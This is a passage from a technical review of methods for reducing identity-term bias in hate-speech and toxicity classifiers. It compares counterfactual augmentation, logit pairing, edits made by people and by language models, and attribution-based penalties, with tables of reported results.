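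Garg and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and compared both methods with a third, called blindness, which replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder token. The input then shows that the text mentions a group but not which one. (A later section covers such masking in BERT.) They used 35 identity terms in training and held back 12 others, plus three two-word terms. The test comments came from a different forum, where identity terms are more common. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

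| Method | Gap, harmless comments, training terms | Gap, harmless comments, held-out terms | Gap, toxic comments, training terms | Difference in true negative rate between terms | Difference in true positive rate between terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
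| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.112 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |

Surprisingly, augmentation cut the counterfactual gap on harmless comments by less than a tenth, and the gap on harmless template sentences grew from 0.180 to 0.226. Pairing with λ = 5 almost closed the gap for terms seen in training, and the placeholder closed it by construction. None of the methods helped much with held-out terms. The best result reduced the gap by about a sixth, to 0.076, and the placeholder made practically no difference because it replaces only words on its list.

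The scores for single sentences show what each model had learned:

| Sentence | Baseline | Augmentation | Placeholder | Pairing, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Some people are Christian (held out) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

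With a threshold of 0.5, the placeholder model flags four of these harmless sentences, while the baseline flags one. The placeholder model treats the groups equally, but its shared token has taken on the bad associations of all the words it replaced and scores 0.54 on its own. The pairing model gives a single identity word an average score of 0.12. Its vectors for the different identity words are also nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.87, against 0.25 in the baseline (1 means the same direction). It is not clear why pairing led to a low shared score and the placeholder to a high one, since both make the model treat the words alike.

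Overall AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, but on comments with a training term, the methods that closed the gap passed more harmless text and missed more toxic text. The missed toxic comments were also spread less evenly across terms. With λ = 5, the average difference in true positive rate between two terms rose from 0.082 to 0.112. The weakest penalty, λ = 0.05, was the only setting that improved on the baseline in every column of the first table, but it closed only half of the gap on harmless comments.

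### Pairs that deserve different labels

Some of the detections are lost because swapping and pairing both assume that the identity term does not affect the correct label. This assumption is wrong for asymmetric counterfactuals such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where changing the term can make a toxic comment harmless. Changing the term can also make a harmless comment toxic. Garg and colleagues give the example of a harmless comment about "black power", which may become toxic when the phrase changes to "white power".

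When swapping the identity term changes the correct label, augmentation adds a wrongly labelled example and pairing penalises the model for being right. Suppose a model correctly gives "That's so gay" a probability of 0.9 and "That's so straight" 0.1. The logits are 4.4 apart, so with λ = 5 the penalty is 22, while the classification loss on the first sentence is only 0.1. The model can get a much lower total loss by scoring both sentences the same, either flagging both, which creates a false positive, or passing both, which misses the abuse. Most comments that mention a group are harmless, so the rest of the data will often push the model towards passing both.

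Garg and colleagues looked for this effect in their own results. Among test comments with identity terms, the baseline caught 83 toxic comments that the λ = 5 model missed, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of them had an asymmetric counterfactual. The λ = 5 model caught 20 that the baseline missed, none of them asymmetric. The researchers conclude that asymmetric pairs explain a large part of the loss, but the other 56 missed comments do not fit this explanation. Even without the asymmetric cases, the model lost nearly three detections for each one it gained. This may be because identity terms provide useful evidence of toxicity even in many comments that would still be toxic if they were about another group.

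As a safeguard, they also trained a version that applied the penalty only to harmless comments, where asymmetric pairs should be rarer. With λ = 1, its gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, so it equalised the pairs it was supposed to leave alone. The identity words' vectors had again converged, and a word has the same starting vector in toxic and harmless comments.

### Logit pairing on BERT

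BERT might do better, because its later layers give a word different vectors in different contexts. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) tested this most directly in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on the Gab Hate Corpus and on the Stormfront set, with λ = 0.2 and a list of 77 group terms, and varied only which swaps they used.

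Their own method uses a language model to remove implausible swaps. If a hateful post tells Mexicans to go back to their countries, the post is still hate speech with "Hispanics" in place of "Mexicans", but with "women" it makes little sense. GPT-2, an earlier model from OpenAI that predicts each word from the words before it, can measure this. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities that it assigns to the words:

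log P(x) = Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The filter keeps a swapped copy only if it is at least as likely as the original, P(x′) ≥ P(x). A post that already names the group most typical of its wording has no copies, so the penalty does not apply to it. This was the case for 2.9 per cent of the Gab posts examined. The method depends on GPT-2 having learned common stereotypes, because the method identifies a stereotyped sentence by the drop in likelihood when another group replaces the usual one.

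The filter's choices only partly match human judgement. The researchers took 500 posts that had no swapped copy GPT-2 rated more likely, blanked out the group, and asked annotators to pick it from four options. They chose correctly 75 per cent of the time, well above the 25 per cent expected by chance. But when they chose which of two swaps better preserved a post, they agreed with GPT-2 only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The annotators had also co-written the study.

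The table gives the results for both datasets. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and precision (the share of flagged texts that are hateful). The spread is the standard deviation, across group terms, of the false positive rate on New York Times sentences. The gap is measured on template sentences whose label should not depend on the group.

| Swaps used in the penalty | F1, Gab / Stormfront | Spread, Gab / Stormfront | Gap, Gab / Stormfront |
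|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BERT) | 73.3 / 78.5 | 6.6 / 11.5 | 1.99 / 1.16 |
| All swaps, harmless posts only | 70.0 / 77.6 | 7.7 / 5.0 | 1.98 / 0.98 |
| Groups of the same category | 62.1 / 80.3 | 0.2 / 9.8 | 2.24 / 1.06 |
| Random words | 66.5 / 80.6 | 2.7 / 1.6 | 1.24 / 0.99 |
| Likelihood filter | 73.3 / 82.0 | 2.4 / 2.0 | 0.87 / 0.53 |

Pairing can thus work on BERT without losing accuracy, but only with the right swaps. Penalising only harmless texts, as Garg and colleagues had done, left the gap on the Gab model unchanged and lowered its F1 by three points. Swapping in random words instead of group terms reduced the gap more than that rule did on Gab and about as much on Stormfront. Part of the benefit must therefore come from making the model less sensitive to whatever word is in that position, rather than from teaching it that particular groups are equivalent.

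Some of the measurements are hard to interpret. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues define the gap as a difference between logits, but their appendix describes the calculation as a cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1 and so could not produce the reported 1.99. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the size of the differences between them. They also tested stereotyped sentences, for which they argue the score should be free to change with the group. The filter was supposed to leave such sentences alone, but the Gab model's gap on them fell from 2.22 to 0.75. They count this as an improvement, but it could equally mean that the model had become less sensitive to the group where it matters.

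### Longer lists of terms

Since pairing helped so little with held-out terms, an obvious response is to hold back fewer of them. Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, expand a short list automatically. They start from ten known pairs, such as "man" and "woman", and look up the ten nearest neighbours of each word in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar contexts lie close together. They form every combination of the two groups of neighbours, and keep a pair if its two words share enough of their own 500 nearest neighbours:

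shared neighbours / all neighbours of either word ≥ 0.25

This produces pairs such as "boy" and "girl", but also "guy" and "wife" or "boy" and "person", which are poor substitutes for each other in most sentences. They then trained convolutional networks on the Wikipedia comments, adding copies with swapped terms and copies with placeholders. Pairing lowered the average counterfactual gap from 0.0084 to 0.0057 with the short list and to 0.0008 with the long list. However, they measured the gap with swaps from the long list, so the result does not show whether a longer list helps with words it still omits.

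The model with the long list detected substantially fewer toxic comments, classifying 73 per cent of them correctly, compared with 83 per cent for the untreated network. Accuracy on harmless comments rose from 93 to 95 per cent. Overall accuracy went up slightly because harmless comments are much more common. On the Stormfront sentences, accuracy on hateful text fell from 84 to 79 per cent.

In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) used people instead of word vectors to build the list. Linguists and paid contributors expanded terms from public glossaries and population statistics into a lexicon of 15,123 entries, over 90 per cent of which concern race, nationality or ethnicity. The lexicon also records whether a word has other meanings, and the accompanying software uses grammar to distinguish "black" describing people from "black" the colour. Swapping terms by plain word search would turn "black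 coffee" into "Asian coffee" and add noise to the training set.

Klu and Sethi repeated Dixon and colleagues' balancing experiment on Civil Comments. Adding harmless Wikipedia text found with the lexicon made performance more even across groups but lower overall. Adding five swapped copies per label instead gave both the highest AUCs and the smallest differences between groups on template sentences.

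Logit pairing performed less well. Klu and Sethi measured the flip rate, the share of texts whose predicted label changes when the identity term does, and report the difference between each treated model's rate and the untreated model's. The difference was +0.37 percentage points for pairing with a keyword list, +0.34 for pairing with replacements from the lexicon, and +0.08 for a version that deleted the lexicon's terms instead of replacing them. By this definition, all three models changed their labels slightly more often than the model without pairing. On comments about homosexuality, however, the rates fell by 0.30 to 0.74 points. Klu and Sethi's software allowed only one altered copy per text, which they consider a limitation of the replacement method.

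### Swaps written by language models

A longer list cannot fix sentences in which more than one word depends on the group. "Christians go to church" should become "Jews go to temple", but swapping only the first word produces "Jews go to church", which few people would write. Other swaps have nothing to do with identity, such as changing "white house" to "black house".

Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, therefore let language models rewrite the whole sentence. One method uses a RoBERTa classifier that detects which groups a sentence mentions. The method masks the words that matter most to the classifier, one at a time, until the classifier no longer detects the group. A second model then fills the blanks so that the sentence is about another group. They also asked GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, to rewrite sentences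 directly or to repair the grammar and logic of simple word swaps. They discarded results in which the classifier could not find the new group.

To deal with asymmetric counterfactuals, Dorner and colleagues asked crowd workers whether the two versions of a sentence should get the same treatment in toxicity classification. The workers agreed that they should in more than 75 per cent of cases. Up to a quarter of the pairs might therefore teach a model the wrong thing, but asking people about every pair would be expensive. The researchers instead trained a BERT model on the workers' answers to predict the rest. The model takes both versions as input together, and after each round of training the researchers sent the workers the 1,000 pairs with the least certain predictions. Only pairs that pass this filter go into the logit pairing penalty. The filter uses judgements about fairness instead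 of the GPT-2 filter's guess based on likelihood, but it depends on the crowd workers' views on what is fair.

More natural swaps do not necessarily make a classifier fairer. Bauer and colleagues compared four ways of generating copies of 2,649 posts for their Dutch BERT model. A dictionary sorted by category and part of speech produced 20,393 copies, and the GPT-2 likelihood filter kept 49,104. A large language model produced 21,562 when restricted to their list of group terms and 15,175 without that restriction.

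Dutch grammar caused problems that are mostly absent in English, because adjectives change their endings and many group terms can be a noun or an adjective. The likelihood filter let through ungrammatical sentences and the nonsensical phrase "coming out as young". The language model wrote better Dutch, but when limited to the fixed list, it changed an idiom for discrediting someone, literally "to make someone black", into a meaningless phrase with "white". When it could choose terms freely, it replaced the colours of a football club with levels of education.

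Despite its faulty sentences, the likelihood filter gave the fairest model. It reduced the equalised-odds gap from 0.53 to 0.11, compared with 0.18 for the free language model, 0.25 for the language model with the list and 0.36 for the dictionary. Its counterfactual gap on toxic templates, 0.20, was also the smallest of the four, though larger than the untreated model's. Part of its advantage may come from quantity, since it supplied more than twice as many copies as any other method.

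Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic copies caused the new inconsistency on toxic text. Their own ranking gives this little support, because the free language model wrote the most realistic copies and still had a gap of 0.26. Another possibility is that the untreated model looked consistent on toxic templates because it flagged so many sentences. A model that flags almost every toxic sentence has little room to treat groups differently, and the differences appear once it becomes more selective. On the ordinary test data, the untreated model caught 91 per cent of offensive posts but correctly passed only 72 per cent of acceptable ones. After augmentation, the models caught 80 or 81 per cent of offensive posts and correctly passed 81 to 84 per cent of acceptable ones.

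Recent work extends pairing to models that generate text instead of classifying it. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) varies the demographic information in a prompt, and the responses should keep the same conclusions, recommendations and tone. An open-ended response has no single logit to compare, so the penalty instead uses the score from a reward model, a separate network that rates the quality of each response.

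## Training on edits that change the label

Some counterfactual edits change a text's label, whereas swapping identity terms keeps it the same. A person or a language model makes the smallest edit that turns an abusive text into a harmless one, or the reverse, and the classifier trains on both versions with opposite labels. This method needs no list of identity terms, because the editor decides which words to change.

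*How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a sexism dataset, in which a crowd worker replaced "Females" with "AI". The table lists this edit alongside an identity swap and another edit that would also have changed the label.

| Text | What changed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Females should not commentate on sport | Nothing (original) | Sexist |
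| Males should not commentate on sport | Identity term swapped | Sexist |
| Females should commentate on sport | Claim reversed, identity term kept | Harmless |
| AI should not commentate on sport | Identity term removed | Harmless |

### Why the choice of edit matters

The two versions of an edited text share nearly all their words, so a classifier has to use the words that changed to label both correctly. With either edit in the table, "sport" appears under both labels and stops being a useful clue. That would have helped with the football-heavy Twitter data described earlier.

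The two edits have opposite effects on what the classifier learns about the word "females". If the editor deletes "not", the word appears under both labels, so the classifier has to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart. If the editor replaces "females" with "AI", the gender word is the only difference between the sexist sentence and the harmless one. The AI sentence is correctly labelled as not sexist, but a classifier trained on many such pairs, and few harmless sentences about women, can get most of the pairs right by treating any mention of women as sexist.

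The invented dataset from the first section had 30 abusive and 20 harmless comments with "gay". If an editor adds a harmless version of each abusive comment and keeps the word, the share of "gay" comments that are abusive falls from 60 to 38 per cent. If every edit removes the word, the share stays at 60 per cent, and the data now include 30 harmless comments that differ from abusive ones mainly in lacking "gay". If the researcher also drops half of the original harmless comments to make room for these edits, the share rises to 75 per cent.

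### Better results on unfamiliar data

Sen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on two datasets that include edited texts. The sexism set has 2,854 original texts and 912 edits by crowd workers, all turning sexist texts into harmless ones. The hate speech set has 12,291 originals and 10,948 edits by expert annotators, some turning hateful texts into harmless ones and others the reverse. For hate speech, half of the training texts were originals and half were edits. For sexism, half were original sexist texts, a quarter were original harmless texts and a quarter were edited harmless texts. The comparison models were trained on the same number of texts, all originals, so the amount of data cannot explain any difference.

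Training on the edits made BERT slightly worse on test texts from the same source as the training data. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the abusive and the harmless class, fell from 0.84 to 0.81 for sexism and from 0.98 to 0.93 for hate speech. On posts from other datasets, macro F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism and from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech. We would expect this pattern if the edits weaken clues that work only within one dataset.

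Sen and colleagues checked which words mattered most to a simple word-count classifier, whose weights are easier to interpret than BERT's. When it was trained without edits, its most important words for sexism included "football". Training with edits put more gender words among the top words for sexism, and more slurs aimed at particular groups among those for hate speech. Sen and colleagues considered this an improvement because such words relate to sexism and hate speech in any dataset. They also warned that a model that relies more on identity terms might misclassify harmless posts containing them, such as a user's account of being abused.

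### More false alarms on harmless text

A year later, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested for exactly this, using the same training data and mixes. One test set consisted of posts from other datasets that contain a gender word (for sexism) or an identity term or slur (for hate speech). The other was HateCheck, from which the sexism models got only the 509 sentences about women. These are the results for BERT:

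| Test | Harmless texts flagged, originals only | Harmless texts flagged, with edits | Abuse missed, originals only | Abuse missed, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, posts with gender words | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, posts with identity terms | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

Training on the edits raised the false positive rate in three of the four tests, and more than doubled it for sexism on ordinary posts. Macro F1 went up in all four, so a researcher who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

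Some of the increase may come from the model scoring all texts higher, which a platform could offset by raising its threshold. Sen and colleagues did not report ranking scores, which would show how much of it does, but their error rates give a rough idea. On posts with gender words, the true positive rate exceeded the false positive rate by 20 percentage points when the model was trained without edits and by 30 when it was trained with them, so the model had probably become better at telling sexist posts from harmless ones. On the HateCheck sentences about women, the gap was 11 points without edits and 10 with them, so the edits seem to have made the model more likely to flag these sentences but no better at distinguishing the hateful ones.

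The study's design may also exaggerate the harm. To keep the training sets the same size, edits replaced half the original harmless texts in the sexism data, and the removed texts presumably included many that mention women. Adding the edits while keeping all the originals might have produced fewer false positives, but the study did not test this.

The hate speech model's result on HateCheck is a large exception. When trained with edits, the model correctly passed sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the model trained without edits had flagged. Sen and colleagues suggest that the type of edit explains this, since over half of the hate speech edits change an emotional word. The test's design probably helped too, because many of HateCheck's harmless sentences are close copies of hateful ones, and training on pairs of near-identical sentences prepares a model to tell them apart.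 The same model did worse on harmless posts from real users.

### Which edits did most harm

Sen and colleagues used word lists to sort the edits into categories, and one edit could belong to several. They checked 100 pairs by hand and found that the lists had categorised 89 correctly. In the sexism data, 79 per cent of edits changed a gender word and only 10 per cent a negation such as "not". The hate speech edits were more varied: 55 per cent changed an emotional word, 23 per cent an identity term or slur, 21 per cent a gender word, 16 per cent a negation and 13 per cent a hedge such as "maybe".

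They then trained separate BERT models, each with one kind of edit making up a fifth of its training data. Edits to gender words (for sexism) or to identity terms and slurs (for hate speech) led to the highest false positive rates on HateCheck in both tasks, and also on the hate speech posts with identity terms. For hate speech on HateCheck, F1 was no better despite the extra false positives. Training on an equal mixture of these edits and other kinds kept the F1 and lowered the false positive rate.

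The hate speech category is broader than ideal because its word list contains both slurs and descriptive identity terms. Removing a slur is a sensible edit, but removing a descriptive term such as "immigrants" could cause identity-term bias. The effect of removing only descriptive terms may be larger than these results suggest.

The number of edits probably matters too. On sexism texts from the same source as the training data, the false positive rate for texts with gender words was 21 per cent for the model trained without edits, 29 per cent with gender-word edits and 27 per cent with other edits. It was 41 per cent for the model trained with the full share of edits, of all kinds.

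### Edits by people and by language models

Paying people to edit thousands of texts is slow and expensive, so in *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared the existing human edits with edits from three language models: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Google's Flan-T5, and Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to alter sentences. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on each kind of edit. Edited texts again made up half of the training data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. They tested the models on HateCheck and several datasets from other sources.

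Training on human edits gave the best average F1 for hate speech, and a mixture of human and machine edits gave the best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came a fairly close second to the human ones. RoBERTa did poorly on data from other sources after training on edits from Flan-T5 or Polyjuice.

The main reason is that many machine edits failed to change the label. Two of the researchers judged 100 edits from each language model for each task, without seeing the originals. ChatGPT's edits failed in 14 per cent of cases for sexism and 42 per cent for hate speech. For the other two models together, the overall figures imply a failure rate of around 80 per cent. The failed edits were wrongly labelled in training because each had been given the opposite label to its original. Flan-T5, for example, turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into the claim that men are less willing, which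 is still a stereotype but was labelled harmless. Some of ChatGPT's supposedly hateful edits were refusals to write hate speech.

To find such cases without reading every text, Sen and colleagues used a measure called pointwise V-information (PVI). It compares how well a trained model predicts the label with and without the text:

PVI = log₂ p(label | text) − log₂ p(label | no text)

When two labels are equally common, a model that doesn't see the text gives each a probability of 0.5. If seeing the text makes the model certain of the correct label, the PVI is 1. A negative PVI means that the text makes the model favour the other label. The edit about men and risk had a PVI of −1.91, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.13 for its supposed label. Researchers could check the edits with the lowest PVI first.

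A high score does not make an edit good, though. In the sexism data, edits that deleted a gender word were easier for the model to learn, probably because the edited text was no longer about gender. In the hate speech data, hateful edits that added an identity term were also easier to learn. Sen and colleagues warn that such edits strengthen the link between identity terms and the hateful label. Both ChatGPT and the crowd workers mostly deleted gender words to make a sexist text harmless, so generating edits automatically does not avoid the problem seen in 2022.

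ChatGPT also tended to reuse one word when it made harmless texts hateful. The five hateful edits with the highest PVI all contain "filthy", as in a sentence about an African neighbour. These edits mostly keep the mention of the group and add abuse, which is suitable for reducing identity-term bias, but a classifier could label them all correctly just by detecting that adjective.

### Newer text generators

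Later language models have narrowed the gap with human editors. In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to edit the same sexism data and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Training data | Original test texts | Human-edited test texts | Texts from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 92.7 | 49.2 | 81.0 |
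| With human edits | 91.8 | 91.8 | 83.1 |
| With GPT-4o-mini edits and contrastive learning | 93.1 | 88.5 | 83.4 |

Contrastive learning adds a term to the loss that moves a text's classification vector away from that of its edited version and towards that of a copy with some unimportant words hidden. The model trained on human edits had no such term, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the edits. When neither model used the term, in a test on two other tasks, the one trained on machine edits was slightly better at judging the sentiment of reviews and tweets from other sources (89.6 against 88.9 per cent) but worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another (68.8 against 71.6).

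*Inclusive Counterfactual Generation* reports that hate speech models trained on edits by language models can outperform those trained on human edits, and argues that minimal human edits often leave offensive content in. Results for other kinds of machine-written data are mixed. *PersonaHate* (2026) uses several language models to write new training examples about many identity groups instead of editing existing ones, which improved detectors on four outside benchmarks. Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, found that the benefit of synthetic data varied greatly between target groups and that simpler augmentation sometimes worked better. Repetitive wording is also still a problem. In *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs*, versions of Llama 3 and Qwen reused a few insults when they made neutral texts toxic. Models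 trained on the results to rewrite toxic text politely did up to 30 per cent worse than models trained on human data.

Checking each edit automatically is a partial remedy for edits that fail to change the label. *Disarming Strategic Text* (Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) uses several language models to identify by consensus which words break a platform's rules, rewrites only those words, and keeps the new version only if a further check finds that the label has changed. On advertisements and toxic comments, this raised the area under the precision–recall curve by up to 6.3 points. That area summarises how precise a model stays as it catches more abuse. The best proportion of edits depended on the task.

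The reliability of the check depends on the model that performs it. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Truth or Twist?* that the measured success of label changes varies with the model used as judge. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025), which studies sentiment rather than abuse, language models rated GPT-4's edits 0.98 out of 1 for how clearly the label had changed, while people rated them 0.79.

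So the finding that people make better edits no longer holds in every test. These tests do not address the finding about false positives, because accuracy and precision–recall scores do not measure how a model treats harmless text with identity terms. An automatic label check would not help either, since "AI should not commentate on sport" passes it.

A more direct solution is to prevent the editor from changing the identity term. *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that could do this. A language model breaks a text into short statements of subject, verb and object, changes those that determine the label, keeps those that contain suspect words, and writes a new text from them. To find the suspect words, the method trains several classifiers and picks words that are important to only a minority of them. This would often fail in moderation data, because classifiers trained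 on the same skewed comments would probably all rely on "gay", so the method would treat the word as a legitimate reason for the label. A developer can add suspect words by hand, but would then need an identity list again. The experiments mainly covered sentiment and inference between sentences, so the method's effect on a moderation model's false positives is unknown.

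## Penalising the importance of identity words

Explanation regularisation makes a model rely less on identity terms by changing the training loss instead of the training texts, which swaps and edits change. During fine-tuning, the training program measures how much each identity term contributes to a text's score and adds a penalty to the loss when the contribution is large.

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, tried this at Google with a convolutional network. Their penalty grew with the distance between each word's importance and a target value, which they set to zero for identity terms. They reported less bias and no loss of accuracy on the original task. A year later, Kennedy and colleagues applied the idea to BERT, with a measure of importance that takes less computation to train on and depends less on the surrounding words.

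### Measuring a word's importance

The simplest measure is occlusion. The program replaces the word with a padding token, the blank that normally fills short texts up to a fixed length, and records how far the logit falls:

occlusion score of w in x = s(x) − s(x \ w)

Here s(x) is the logit of the text x, and x \ w is the same text with the word w replaced by padding. A positive score means the word pushes the prediction towards the hateful label.

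However, this score mixes the word's own effect with the effect of its interaction with the surrounding words. "I really can't stand immigrants" is hateful, but it is no longer hateful when "immigrants" is replaced with a blank. An accurate model must give the second version a much lower logit, and penalising the occlusion score would discourage this.

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, proposed Sampling and Occlusion to separate the two effects. It works as follows:

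1. Mark a window of words around the identity term, and keep the rest of the text.
2. Let a language model fill the window with other plausible words, several times over.
3. Calculate the occlusion score of the identity term in each version.
4. Average the scores.

φ(w) = average over sampled contexts x̂ of [ s(x̂) − s(x̂ \ w) ]

With invented logits and a window of one word on each side, the calculation for "Muslim" might look like this:

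| Sampled context | Logit with "Muslim" | Logit with padding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some Muslim students live nearby | 0.3 | −1.2 | 1.5 |
| Two Muslim doctors live nearby | −0.4 | −1.3 | 0.9 |
| The Muslim brothers live nearby | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

The average change, φ, is 1.0. In this model the word "Muslim" adds about one point to the logit of a harmless sentence.

Jin and colleagues tested both measures on BERT models that judge whether a review is positive or negative. They compared each word's importance with its weight in a simple word-count classifier, which gives a word the same weight in every context. On Yelp reviews, the correlation was 0.38 for plain occlusion and 0.70 for Sampling and Occlusion.

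### From importance to a penalty

Kennedy and colleagues add the squared importance of every listed identity term in a text to the classification loss L′:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

The researcher sets α, the strength of the penalty. For "Muslim" in the table, φ is 1.0, so at α = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 1.0² = 0.1, about as large as the classification loss when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. Because φ is squared, doubling a term's importance quadruples its penalty, and a term that lowers the score is penalised as much as one that raises it by the same amount.

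The penalty applies to the word's average effect, so the model can still use the word in combination with its context. Suppose "immigrants" raises the logit by 2 in one hostile context and lowers it by 1 in each of two friendly ones. If the three contexts are equally likely, the average effect is zero and so is the penalty. With a penalty on plain occlusion, the hostile text would instead incur a penalty of 0.1 × 2² = 0.4.

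In practice the model has less freedom than this suggests. To save time, Kennedy and colleagues sampled only five contexts for each term during training, and the average of five samples is rarely exactly zero even if the true average is. If the changes have a variance of σ² across contexts, the expected penalty with K samples is:

α (φ² + σ² / K)

In the example, σ² is 2, so the penalty averages 0.04 with five samples, compared with 0.2 for plain occlusion, which in effect uses one sample. Words outside the window stay the same in every sample, so the penalty still discourages combinations of the identity word with those words.

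### Results on Gab, Stormfront and the news

Kennedy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on the Gab Hate Corpus and, separately, on the Stormfront sentences. On Gab they penalised the importance of all 25 terms from their word-count classifier. On Stormfront they penalised only the ten that also ranked highly in a classifier trained on that set. They compared the penalty with deleting the listed terms (word removal).

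To test for false positives, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles, an equal number for each of the 25 terms, and assumed that none was hateful apart from quotations. Accuracy on these articles is therefore the share that the model labels as not hateful. They tested the Stormfront models only on the 5,000 articles for the ten terms on those models' list. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten training runs, in per cent.

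| Method | F1, Gab | News accuracy, Gab model | F1, Stormfront | News accuracy, Stormfront model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 77.8 ± 4.8 | 55.4 ± 2.9 | 92.3 ± 4.1 |
| Word removal | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 89.8 ± 3.8 | 54.6 ± 1.7 | 92.5 ± 3.4 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 89.4 ± 4.3 | 53.8 ± 1.3 | 95.4 ± 2.3 |
| Sampling and Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2 ± 5.0 | 55.6 ± 1.1 | 93.9 ± 3.6 |
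| Sampling and Occlusion penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 90.1 ± 2.6 | 55.0 ± 1.1 | 95.4 ± 2.0 |

With α = 0.1, the Gab model had the highest F1 but still flagged 17 per cent of the news articles. Raising α to 1.0 cut this to 10 per cent but lowered F1 by almost three points. The stronger penalty still looks better than word removal, which did equally well on the news but caught only 60 per cent of hateful Gab posts, compared with 69 per cent for the penalty.

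Given the spread between runs, with ten runs each, the gain of 1.6 points in F1 over plain BERT at α = 0.1 could easily be chance, but the gain of 12 points on the news at α = 1.0 is too large to be chance. On Stormfront all the differences are small, partly because plain BERT already passed 92 per cent of the articles.

F1 also hides that the stronger penalty lowered precision on Gab posts from 69.9 to 64.3 per cent. In a test set with 372 hateful and 1,214 harmless posts, this implies that the model wrongly flagged roughly 143 harmless posts instead of 107. False positives on Gab therefore rose by about a third, while those on news articles more than halved.

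This may be because the model came to rely on other words common in hostile posts. Kennedy and colleagues ranked words by average importance before and after regularisation. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places and "homosexuality" by 1,368, while "traitor", "infection" and "poisoned" rose. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to recognise dehumanising language. But "stayed", which has no obvious connection with hate, climbed 5,606 places into the top 20, so the model may also have picked up new accidental cues.

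The benefit did not carry over reliably to other hate speech data. When the researchers tested the Gab models on Stormfront, F1 was 42.8 for plain BERT, 41.9 with α = 0.1 and 39.2 with α = 1.0. When they tested the Stormfront models on Gab, the penalty seemed to help, with scores of 53.8, 55.8 and 56.8, although plain BERT's score varied by 5.5 points between runs.

The penalty slows training less than it first appeared to. Liu and Avci reported a thirtyfold increase in training time. They calculated importance from gradients, so training required gradients of those gradients. On Gab, one pass through the training data took 5 minutes for plain BERT, 13 with the occlusion penalty and 20 with Sampling and Occlusion. Memory use rose by 7 per cent. The finished classifier is no slower, because the penalty applies only during training.

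### Less favourable results from other researchers

In *Power of Explanations*, Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022) repeated the Gab experiment with α = 0.1 and the same 25 terms. The penalty lowered both precision and recall (the true positive rate), and average F1 over ten runs was 44.9, compared with 48.6 for plain BERT. They suggest that suppressing a fixed set of words throughout training may prevent the model from finding the best solution.

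All their scores are far below those of Kennedy and colleagues, mostly because a smaller share of their test posts were hateful (10 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in the original experiment). Precision falls when hateful posts are rarer. With the same error rates, the original plain BERT model would have had an F1 of about 53 on their test set, instead of 68.

Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, trained BERT-base on one of three hate speech datasets and tested it on another. Two of the datasets consist of tweets, and annotators wrote the third, which includes harmless sentences designed to resemble hate. Averaged over all six train-test pairs, macro F1 was 57.3 for plain BERT and 54.3 with the Sampling and Occlusion penalty. With the penalty and a separate list of group terms for each training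 set, it was 56.0.

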